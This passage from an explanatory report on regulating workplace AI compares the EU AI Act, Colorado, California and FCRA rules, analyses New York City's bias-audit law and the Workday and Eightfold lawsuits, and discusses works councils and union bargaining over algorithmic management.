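The four laws differ in how much a system must influence a decision before they apply. Suppose a vendor's software ranks an applicant 40th out of 60, and a manager reads her CV and turns her down. Under the AI Act, the ranking tool is high-risk regardless of how much the manager relied on it. Colorado's law applies only if the ranking was more than a trivial factor and affected the result. California's privacy rules would not apply if the manager understood the ranking and made a genuine decision of his own. If the ranking counts as a report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the applicant should have received a copy before the rejection, even if the ranking was only part of the reason.

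| Law | Who is bound | Standard | Who checks | What the worker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Vendors, with some duties for employers | Risk management, suitable data, oversight and "appropriate" accuracy | The vendor before sale, regulators afterwards | Notice of use, an explanation of some decisions, and the public instructions |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Vendors and employers | Disclosure of intended uses, data and known limits; no duty to test | The attorney general, after the fact | Notice, the system's role in an adverse decision, and a chance of human review |
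| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Mainly employers; vendors must supply facts | Risk assessment; hiring tools must work to avoid an opt-out under one exception | The employer, then the privacy agency or attorney general | Notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or appeal in many cases |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, in force | Firms that sell reports, and employers that use them | Reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy" | The worker, through disputes and lawsuits, and federal regulators | A copy of the report before a rejection, and most of her file on request |

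None of the four requires an independent test of an ordinary hiring tool before sale. New York City requires independent bias audits of some hiring tools, but employers are responsible for them.

### Can product rules prevent harmful use?

Zahra Yusifli, a legal researcher, argues that the AI Act's product-safety approach fails to deal with the unequal power between employers and workers. Product rules work less well for a quitting score than for a lift. A lift's manufacturer, the building's owner and the passengers all want it to be safe, but a retailer may want to use a quitting score in a way that hurts the workers it describes. Even if the vendor used representative data, wrote honest instructions and achieved excellent accuracy, the retailer could still use the score to take training away from 500 cashiers.

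Defenders of the Act can reply that it also places duties on employers after the sale. Employers must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. An employer can also take on the vendor's duties. If a call centre bought software to summarise customer complaints and then used it to rank its agents for promotion, the new use would make the software high-risk and the call centre would become its provider under Article 25. The same could happen to a manager who asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. Under the 2026 amendments, the original vendor must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn its product into a high-risk system.

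That reply works for the call centre but not for the retailer. The retailer's quitting score was high-risk from the start, so using it to cut training instead of improving rotas wouldn't make the retailer a provider. The retailer would break the Act only if the vendor's instructions ruled out that use. How well its staff were protected would then depend on instructions written by a company that wants the retailer's business, and a vendor that forbids profitable uses may lose customers to one that doesn't.

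Regulators could counter this by treating the exclusion of workers from training as a foreseeable misuse that the instructions must forbid. Colorado's division of fault may also encourage vendors to forbid it, since a vendor that clearly rules out a use is less likely to pay when an employer ignores the instructions. But that incentive exists only where the use is discriminatory. Yusifli wants separate rules for workplace AI to supplement the Act, and the quitting score supports her case. If the score is equally accurate for every group, testing by the vendor cannot settle whether employers should use it to withhold training, and the question falls to employment law or the cashiers' representatives.

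## Do bias audits and lawsuits make vendors improve their systems?

In 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to enforce independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. That same year, a rejected applicant sued Workday, one of the largest vendors, for discrimination. Both efforts draw on American law that is decades older than the software. So far, neither has clearly led a vendor to fix its product.

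### The four-fifths rule

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to tell employers how officials would judge a hiring test. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the test disadvantages the group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

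The impact ratio expresses the same comparison as a single number. If a tool recommends 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. That is below 0.8, but it doesn't make the tool illegal. The employer can defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and applicants can reply that a less discriminatory test would work as well. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law at work, as calling the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

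The ratio of women's recommendation rate to men's is a rough measure of bias. If a tool recommends three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but one more woman would close the gap. Recommending 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women gives the same ratio, but that difference would be very hard to explain by chance, so investigators also check statistical significance. The ratio can miss a large difference when most people pass. A tool that recommends 98% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.92, which looks acceptable, but it rejects women five times as often as men.

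### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in January 2023, and the city began enforcing it that July. It applies to employers and employment agencies, not to vendors.

An employer first has to decide whether the law covers its tool. The law covers software that uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, if the employer uses it to screen people for hiring or promotion. The city's rules narrow this considerably by requiring that the output be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule conclusions reached in another way. An employer that gives a score 30% of the weight and an interview 40% needs no audit. The same is true of an employer that uses software to search old CVs for people to invite, and of the retailer that uses its quitting score to allocate training.

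If the law applies, an independent auditor must test the tool every year. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool. They also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor may commission one audit and share it with its customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure an audit has been done.

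The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability.

Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out by requesting an alternative process, but under the city's rules, employers don't have to provide one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones,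 and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law sets no pass mark for bias audits. The city's guidance confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on the results, and refers them to discrimination law instead. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the law would let the employer keep using it. One good reason not to set a pass mark is that ratios for small groups are unreliable. The 0.33 is based on only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. But without a pass mark, the law works only if applicants find the audits and avoid the worst employers, or if regulators and lawyers act on the results.

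### A missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits in October and November 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it shows little about shops or warehouses.

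The 5% isn't a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 267 needed an audit. An employer without one may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool or give the tool's score slightly too little weight for the law to apply. A missing notice is also ambiguous, since the employer may have emailed it to applicants. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit or notice can't tell whether the employer broke the law or the law didn't apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

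A regulator could find this out by asking, but New York City rarely did. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. They also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

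The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had drawn the 32 companies it reviewed from lists of employers that had published audits, so it could not have found any that published nothing. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a way of finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints. Employers can therefore expect closer scrutiny than before if they post an audit, but are still fairly unlikely to be caught if they post nothing.

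### What the published audits leave out

Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These results are closer than they look because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. A complete audit has 23 ratios, so if each ratio had a nine in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about four in ten audits would contain at least one low ratio.

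Employers may also be withholding the worst audit results. In interviews for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, auditors said that many tools on the market, if not most, break the four-fifths rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. That can be rational, because the city's fines can't exceed about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help start a much more expensive lawsuit.

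Missing data also makes the published figures less reliable. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to estimate it. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and half of the white applicants, for a ratio of 0.90, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true ratio would be 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation wherever audits disclosed enough data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, as they acknowledge. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%.

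For tools that give scores, an audit based on the median can miss disparities at the cutoff an employer uses. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1.00, or perfect parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio for women at that cutoff is 5/15, or 0.33.

The rules allow auditors to use "test data" when there is too little data on real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit can meet the requirement to calculate ratios, but it can't show how the tool treats applicants.

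### How pooling hides a disparity

An employer may rely on an audit that combines its own data with data from the vendor's other customers. If the employer has never used the tool, the audit may use the other customers' data alone. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs, so a company hiring warehouse supervisors could rely on an audit that includes data from a company hiring sales staff.

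| Position | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse supervisor | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Sales staff | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 0.91 |

Both companies could publish the 0.91 figure. A Black applicant for the supervisor's job would not learn from it that the tool selected Black applicants at three-fifths the rate of white applicants.

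The real pymetrics figures are similar. Across all positions, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, but the ratio was below 0.8 in about a tenth of positions. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that if, in every position with adverse impact, the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as that position's most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have been recommended. The researchers also point out that federal guidelines already call for measuring adverse impact job by job, and that New York's official example appears to merge different employers' data.

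Splitting the data by position leaves many positions with too few applicants for a reliable ratio. An auditor could report the pooled figure alongside a separate ratio for each position large enough to test. Readers often can't tell how much of an employer's own data went into the audit on its website.

### Can a vendor be the employer's agent?

A discrimination lawsuit can go further than an audit, because a court can order a company to change what it does. But employment law mostly covers employers, which makes it harder for applicants to sue a vendor. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. He could have sued the companies one at a time, but none of them had designed the software.

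Federal discrimination law defines an employer to include its agents. Mobley argued that Workday becomes companies' agent when they let its software decide which applicants go forward, because they are delegating a job their own staff used to do. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found this plausible. As Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains, the ruling depended heavily on how much of the decision the software allegedly made. One of Mobley's rejections had arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. On this reasoning, a spreadsheet vendor isn't an agent of every employer that uses its software to sort applicants.

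Under the ruling, the more a tool decides by itself, the more its vendor risks being treated as an agent. A vendor can reduce that risk by designing the tool so that a recruiter confirms each decision. If recruiters simply follow the tool's ranking, as people in experiments often do, this design would protect the vendor without helping the applicant.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action against Workday, a lawsuit that people opt into. On 6 March 2026 she held that job applicants can sue over practices that unintentionally harm older people, HR Dive reported. Other federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law gives that right only to existing employees, so this part of the case could still fail on appeal. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

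The plaintiffs also make a disability claim. They allege that the software uses employment gaps and patterns of medical leave, which are correlated with illnesses such as cancer and asthma, so the claim doesn't require the software to have data on anyone's diagnosis.

None of these rulings is a finding that Workday discriminated. At this stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing summed up the March order as "not much, carry on" and thought the excitement over it was overdone.

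### Workday's defence

The evidence became relevant on 10 November 2026, when Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions, because recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. It says the three features in dispute came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also argues that, for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that the features scored them.

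That last point is serious because an applicant sees a rejection but not the reason for it, and many of Workday's customers never enabled the features. The plaintiffs' statements cover 112 employers that had enabled at least one feature and nearly 500 that hadn't, and Workday says they describe the same results from both groups, either rejection or silence. But this comparison is weaker than it sounds. Most applications for most jobs fail, so people will report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the software makes them more common for older applicants. Rejection rates by age at each kind of employer would help.

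Nobody has produced that rate. The main group claim in the best-known lawsuit over biased hiring software concerns age, but according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over did not include it. A New York audit wouldn't have supplied the missing age data, since it covers only sex and race.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Few would think one lost job application worth a lawsuit, so the pressure on Workday would fall sharply even if the agent theory survived.

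### Applicant profiles as consumer reports

In another lawsuit, the plaintiffs don't have to prove discrimination. In January 2026, job-seekers Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software builds profiles of applicants and scores their match to a job from zero to five. They argue that these profiles are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so applicants should have been able to see them and dispute mistakes before an employer relied on them.

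If that is right, the plaintiffs need to show only that Eightfold skipped the procedure, not that the scores were biased or even wrong. The act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations without proof of loss, so a class of 50,000 applicants could claim between $5 million and $50 million.

Eightfold replied that it works with data that applicants share or its customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media. The plaintiffs say it gathers much more. This disagreement is central because the act may not cover a vendor whose software only processes an employer's own files. A win for the plaintiffs would probably force Eightfold to change its product, for example by letting applicants see and correct their profiles, but it wouldn't make the scores any better at predicting who can do the job.

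### Washington withdraws, some states don't

Most claims of algorithmic bias allege disparate impact, which is unintentional discrimination that results from a neutral-looking practice. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority they legally could (Executive Order 14281). That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The year before, it had filed a brief supporting Mobley's lawsuit against Workday.

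The order didn't change Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. Congress wrote disparate impact into that law in 1991, and applicants can still sue on that basis themselves. But they have lost the help of the EEOC, which could demand a company's records before any lawsuit began. The change also weakened New York's audit law. Wright and colleagues say the threat of EEOC enforcement was supposed to help make employers act on a bad audit, but that threat has largely gone.

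State law now matters more. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in hiring and other job decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, although blaming the software was never a strong defence anywhere.

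California's law may reach furthest, because so many vendors have their headquarters there. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that a company acting as an employer's agent can be liable for discrimination if it has at least five employees. On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin let claims under that law proceed against Workday even for plaintiffs who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). If that ruling stands, vendors based in California could face nationwide claims under state law even if the federal government does little.

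### Has any product changed?

The clearest reaction to New York's law came from an employer, not a vendor. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. It therefore doesn't need an audit, and the software presumably works as before for applicants elsewhere. Another employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have stopped using the tool in New York or simply hidden the result, and it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

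The repeated audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined don't reliably show whether tools are getting better. They found 13 cases with reports for both 2023 and 2024, but some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and many gave no version number. A better ratio could therefore mean a better tool or just different applicants. Requiring a version number and new data would be an easy improvement.

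There is better evidence that the old four-fifths rule has shaped products. Pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before using it. In a study the company funded, outside researchers confirmed that the seven models they inspected had been built this way. Pymetrics was doing this before New York's law took effect, which shows that a vendor will design its models to meet a numerical threshold when its customers could be sued over it. But the models still had adverse impact in many positions once real applicants used them, which a vendor that tests only before the sale would miss. Perhaps those applicants differed from the people in the development data.

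HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces in new video assessments in 2020, although no court or mandatory audit had required it to. The privacy group EPIC had complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission a few months earlier. HireVue said that the facial data added little to what it could learn from people's words. Both the complaint and the weak results probably influenced the decision, but it's impossible to say how much.

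Lawsuits could have a stronger effect than this record suggests, since *Mobley* hasn't reached trial and a large award would make other vendors take notice. But like Colorado's disclosure rules, lawsuits can also reward vendors for not checking their systems for bias. For example, an age claim is harder to prove against a company that never collects applicants' ages. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, counter this by making evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when a court judges a discrimination claim. A vendor that looked for a problem and fixed it is then better placed than one that avoided looking, whereas a New York employer that publishes a bad audit is no better placed than one that avoided an audit.

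## How can workers share control over deployment, and does it help?

Audits and lawsuits usually come after an employer has bought a system, and often after someone has lost a job because of it. Workers' representatives can get involved earlier and raise things an auditor wouldn't know to look for, such as which cashiers work at the returns desk. How much they achieve depends on what happens when the employer disagrees. A German works council can keep a monitoring system switched off until the two sides reach a deal or a board with a neutral chair imposes one. A Spanish works council can learn how an algorithm works but has to persuade the employer to change it. Most American workers have no representatives.

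### Information, consultation, bargaining and consent

| Right | What the employer must do | What workers can stop or change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell them about the system | Nothing directly, though they may find grounds for a complaint |
| Consultation | Hear and answer their views before deciding | Whatever they can persuade the employer to change; a court may halt a launch that comes too early |
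| Bargaining | Negotiate in good faith | Anything they can win in a contract, if necessary by striking |
| Consent | Get their agreement first | The launch itself, until the sides agree or a third party rules |

If the retailer only has to inform its cashiers about the quitting score, they may learn that it uses the score to decide who gets training, but 500 of them still lose their training places. If it has to consult them, they can argue that the score is unfair to students, but the retailer can go ahead anyway. In bargaining, they could accept the score for rotas in return for a written promise not to use it for training. If the retailer needs their consent, it will probably have to offer that promise itself.

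Consultation is the general rule in the EU. A 2002 directive requires employers to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. It covers either firms with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on the country. An employer that still disagrees after consulting can go ahead, but a court may stop one that doesn't wait. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend AI tools that it had begun to pilot before its staff committee had given an opinion.

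### How co-determination works in Germany

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of consent, known as co-determination, over monitoring technology. Employees can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but they have to organise the election. If the retailer had German stores with a council, the quitting score would go through roughly the following steps.

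The retailer would first have to tell the council about its plans, including any use of AI, early enough for the council's suggestions to affect them. The council could then ask for an expert at the retailer's expense. A council normally has to show that it needs an expert, but since 2021 the law has treated one as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI. The two sides still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

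Section 87 of the act then requires the council's agreement before an employer introduces or uses technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any device that can monitor people, whatever the employer intends, so a score built from absences and shift swaps would almost certainly count. The council and the retailer would negotiate a works agreement, which protects every employee directly, whether or not they belong to a union. The agreement might limit the score to planning rotas and hide individual scores from store managers.

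If the talks fail, the council can't call a strike, but either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, often a labour judge. A court appoints the chair if the two sides can't agree on one. The chair abstains from the first vote. If there is no majority, the board discusses the matter again and the chair votes too. The board's decision has the same force as an agreement, although a labour court can overturn it if the board has exceeded its discretion. Until the board decides, the retailer may not use the score, and the council can ask a court to stop it if it does.

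The council therefore doesn't have a full veto, because a chair persuaded by the retailer's case can impose the score against the council's wishes. But the retailer pays for both the board and the expert and can't use the software in the meantime, so it has good reasons to compromise early.

The right generally covers only monitoring of people whom the employer can identify, though the courts have extended it to small groups in which everyone feels the pressure of the group's results. A map that rated whole stores, like the one at Whole Foods, might fall outside it. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. The bigger limit is that fewer than a tenth of eligible German workplaces have a works council, although these are mostly large workplaces and employ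 roughly four in ten private-sector workers.

At Deutsche Telekom, the group works council has used these rights to win an agreement that covers planning as well as individual products. Management must consult the council before buying new technology and disclose the digital projects planned for the next two years. This deals with the complaint from British call centres that consultation came after the decision to buy. But the law doesn't guarantee such a result. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares works councils' efforts at three German technology companies to find out what conditions give workers influence over AI tools.

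### Platforms and Spain

The Platform Work Directive's human review rules protect individual couriers after a decision has been made about them. Article 13 also requires a platform to consult the couriers' representatives before it makes decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems or substantially change how they are used. The representatives can't block a system, but they can choose an expert to help them if they need one. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate.

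Article 13 also protects fewer people than the directive's bans on prediction do, because it covers only platform workers with an employment relationship. Representatives of self-employed couriers have rights to information about the software but no right to be consulted, so a platform can avoid consultation by successfully arguing that its couriers are self-employed. In most member states, none of these rules are in force yet. On 1 December, the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, of the 27 member states, had adopted the necessary laws.

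Spain wasn't on that list, but it has had a broader disclosure rule since 2021. The law that introduced it is best known for classing food couriers as employees, but the disclosure rule applies in every industry. Employers must tell the works council the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system, including profiling, that affects decisions about working conditions or about who gets and keeps a job. The retailer's Spanish cashiers could therefore learn, through their council, that absences raise a quitting score and that a score above 0.30 means losing a training place.

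An older part of Spain's Workers' Statute lets the works council write a report before the employer introduces or revises systems for organising and monitoring work. The council has 15 days, and the employer doesn't have to follow its advice. Fifteen days is very little time to examine a predictive model without an expert, though it may be enough to object to a new clocking-in machine.

### What American unions have won

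American employers must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and other conditions of employment. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 1997 that hidden surveillance cameras are a condition of employment, and the same reasoning should cover a score that affects discipline or pay. The union can demand the information it needs to negotiate. But if the two sides reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may usually impose its final offer. The union can then strike, unless its contract forbids it. Many contracts also reserve certain decisions to management, and the employer may argue that the union thereby gave up its right to bargain over software.

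The 2023 national contract between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters union bars UPS from installing cameras that face the driver. It also limits UPS's power to dismiss a driver solely because of GPS tracking data, with an exception for dishonesty. The GPS clause applies to any successor system, so UPS can't avoid it by replacing the trackers. The clause doesn't depend on a state legislature, as California's new rule on sole reliance does, and drivers can enforce it through the union's grievance procedure.

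The Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with the large Las Vegas casino companies require advance notice of new technology and let the union bargain over technology that tracks workers' location. A worker who loses a job to new technology receives $2,000 for each year of service. None of these clauses is mainly about prediction. The UPS GPS clause restricts what the company may use as evidence, and UPS might not break it by using a safety-risk score to take drivers off the road without dismissing them.

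### California lets a union contract replace the law

A union contract can also exempt the parties it covers from California's new law, SB 947. Under section 1526.5, the contract must waive the law in clear and unambiguous terms, expressly set out pay and working conditions, and provide "protection from algorithmic management".

The law doesn't define algorithmic management or set a minimum level of protection. A contract that required an independent investigation before any dismissal based on software would easily satisfy the last condition, but an employer could argue that a single sentence promising "fair use of technology" does too. The waiver also can't be partial, so it removes the duty to corroborate a dismissal, the ban on inferring protected status and the law's own protection against retaliation. Other laws against discrimination and retaliation still apply.

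The vetoed SB 7 contained the same waiver, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, so it wasn't a late concession to employers. The state's union federation sponsored both bills. There is a reasonable case for the waiver, because the law's main duties concern only discipline and dismissal, and a union may be able to get rules on training, rotas and pay in exchange. A strong union could make that trade well, but a weak one might give up the law's protections for a small pay rise. Since the law is a minimum, a union can also negotiate extra protection without signing a waiver, which will usually be safer.

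### Has the Commission proposed the Quality Jobs Act?

The European Commission hadn't published the Quality Jobs Act by 1 December 2026. On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters ahead of the Act's publication, according to the EFBWW, a federation of construction unions that helped organise the rally. Their demands were about subcontracting and labour inspections rather than software, so even unions will divide their attention between algorithmic management and other issues.

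The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas the Act may cover. The stated aims are to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. In August the Commission had not yet confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. Separate directives might be better for algorithmic management, because a dispute over subcontracting would then be less likely to delay the rules on it.

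The European Parliament has already recommended a directive on the subject. It reasoned, as quoted in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, that the GDPR takes an individualistic approach and grants no collective rights. A cashier can ask for her own data, but the GDPR gives her and her colleagues no right to negotiate over the threshold that affects them all. Any proposal still has to pass the Parliament and the member states, which then need time to write it into national law, so the retailer's cashiers are unlikely to benefit before the end of the decade.

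### Why unions want more than consultation

European unions want binding rules on algorithmic management. ETUC (2026), the confederation that represents them in Brussels, listed it among the subjects that need legislation. *Tekoälyn käyttö työelämässä tarvitsee sitovat pelisäännöt* (2026), an article by Finunions, the Finnish unions' Brussels office, argues that participation must mean more than a hearing or being informed afterwards. Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining to cover the design of a system and the decision to introduce it. They also want employers to assess the risks beforehand and suspend systems that prove harmful.

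The argument for bargaining is that an employer that needs a deal has to find out which changes matter most to workers and which it can most easily accept. An employer that only has to consult loses nothing by rejecting every suggestion. In bargaining, the retailer might discover that the cashiers don't mind the quitting score itself but strongly object to store managers seeing it. The retailer would give up very little by restricting access, but might never have thought of doing so otherwise.

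Employers' main worry is delay. The German right covers so much ordinary software that in 2018 the Federal Labour Court applied it to a spreadsheet of staff attendance and refused to make an exception for minor cases. German employers' associations have long asked for a narrower rule that would cover only systems meant for monitoring. Delay can hurt workers too. If a safety-risk score would prevent eight crashes a year, delaying it by six months for negotiation would result in four more crashes.

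A good agreement can reduce this problem. The two sides could approve a category of software once, allow routine updates automatically, and renegotiate only when the employer adds a new purpose or kind of data. A deadline for setting up the conciliation board would also help. Exempting all software that isn't *meant* to monitor people would go too far, since an employer can buy a scheduling tool in good faith and use its records for discipline a year later.

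The other complaint is duplication. BusinessEurope, the main EU employers' federation, has argued that existing laws already cover algorithmic management. An employer that wants to introduce a safety-risk score in Germany may need a data protection impact assessment and a works agreement, and from December 2027 it will also have to notify workers and their representatives under the AI Act. Much of the content will be the same. That is a reason to let one document serve several laws, but the negotiation is still needed because none of the paperwork gives workers a say. California's SB 947 reduces some duplication. Under section 1526.3, an employer that complies with the law's notice rules doesn't have to follow substantially similar notice rules in other state laws, though there are exceptions, notably for the privacy agency's rules.

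### What the evidence shows

The most direct test comes from the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. Participants used a simulated algorithmic management system whose adjustable settings affected the firm's productivity and the quality of the jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the system should work, and agreed on a design that they believed would preserve the productivity gains while making the jobs better.

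Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as showing that consultation preserved productivity and improved job quality. This slightly overstates the result, which depends on participants' predictions of the design's effects. No one ran the agreed design in a working factory for a year to measure output or sick days. Milanez calls for further research with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

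Germany is also an unusual place to test consultation because, even in a friendly discussion, managers and the works council both know that the council could refuse its consent to the real system. The experiment is therefore better evidence for consultation backed by a stronger right than for consultation alone. If anything, this supports Aloisi and De Stefano's case for bargaining, but only a comparison with firms where representatives can just advise could confirm it.

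BT deployed a scheduling system designed jointly with its engineers, and by Adams-Prassl's account it worked out well for both the company and the engineers. But this is one company, and nobody knows what a system designed without the engineers would have saved. BT also had advantages few employers share. It built the software itself, so it could change the design without asking a vendor, and it has long dealt with a well-organised union.

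The nature of the problem may have mattered even more. An engineer and her employer both lose when the software sends her across the county for a job that a colleague could have done next door. The factory simulation also had room for a design that suited both sides. Other predictions leave less room for such a design. Every dollar that a delivery company saves by guessing Ana's lowest acceptable wage comes out of her pay, and joint design can't change that. Workers need the power to refuse such a system, which a design workshop won't give them.

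Surveys support the same conclusion as these cases but are harder to interpret. The OECD has found that consultation is associated with better outcomes for workers whose employers use AI, but employers that consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways. A later OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries found that 67% of American firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe (reported in Stan, 2026, *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*). The article's headline attributes the gap to the law. The law may well explain some of it, but European law also makes dismissal harder in general, and managers in different countries may not mean the same thing by a sanction. Comparing Germany with France, where staff committees are consulted on new technology but can't veto it, would be a better test of the value of consent.

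Research has found little evidence that co-determination in general damages firms. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), a review by Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer, found zero or small positive effects on both workers and firms, including on productivity. One explanation it offers is that the laws give workers little real authority. Much of the evidence concerns workers' seats on company boards, which are very different from a works council's talks about software. But *Voice at Work*, by Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, also found limited effects from the shop-floor representation that Finland introduced in 2008.

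These findings should reassure employers more than they encourage unions. If sharing control seriously harmed firms, decades of data would probably show it. But a right that changes little on average may also protect few people, and firm-level averages can't show whether works councils stopped particular systems that would have done harm.

### An agreement for a safety-risk score

Suppose a delivery company with 400 drivers wants to use a score to predict who will crash in the next six months. About 20 drivers would normally crash in that time. The score flags 60 drivers, nine of whom would crash. The flagged drivers are three times as likely to crash as the average driver, but 51 of the 60 are false alarms. The company and the drivers' union could agree on terms for using the score.

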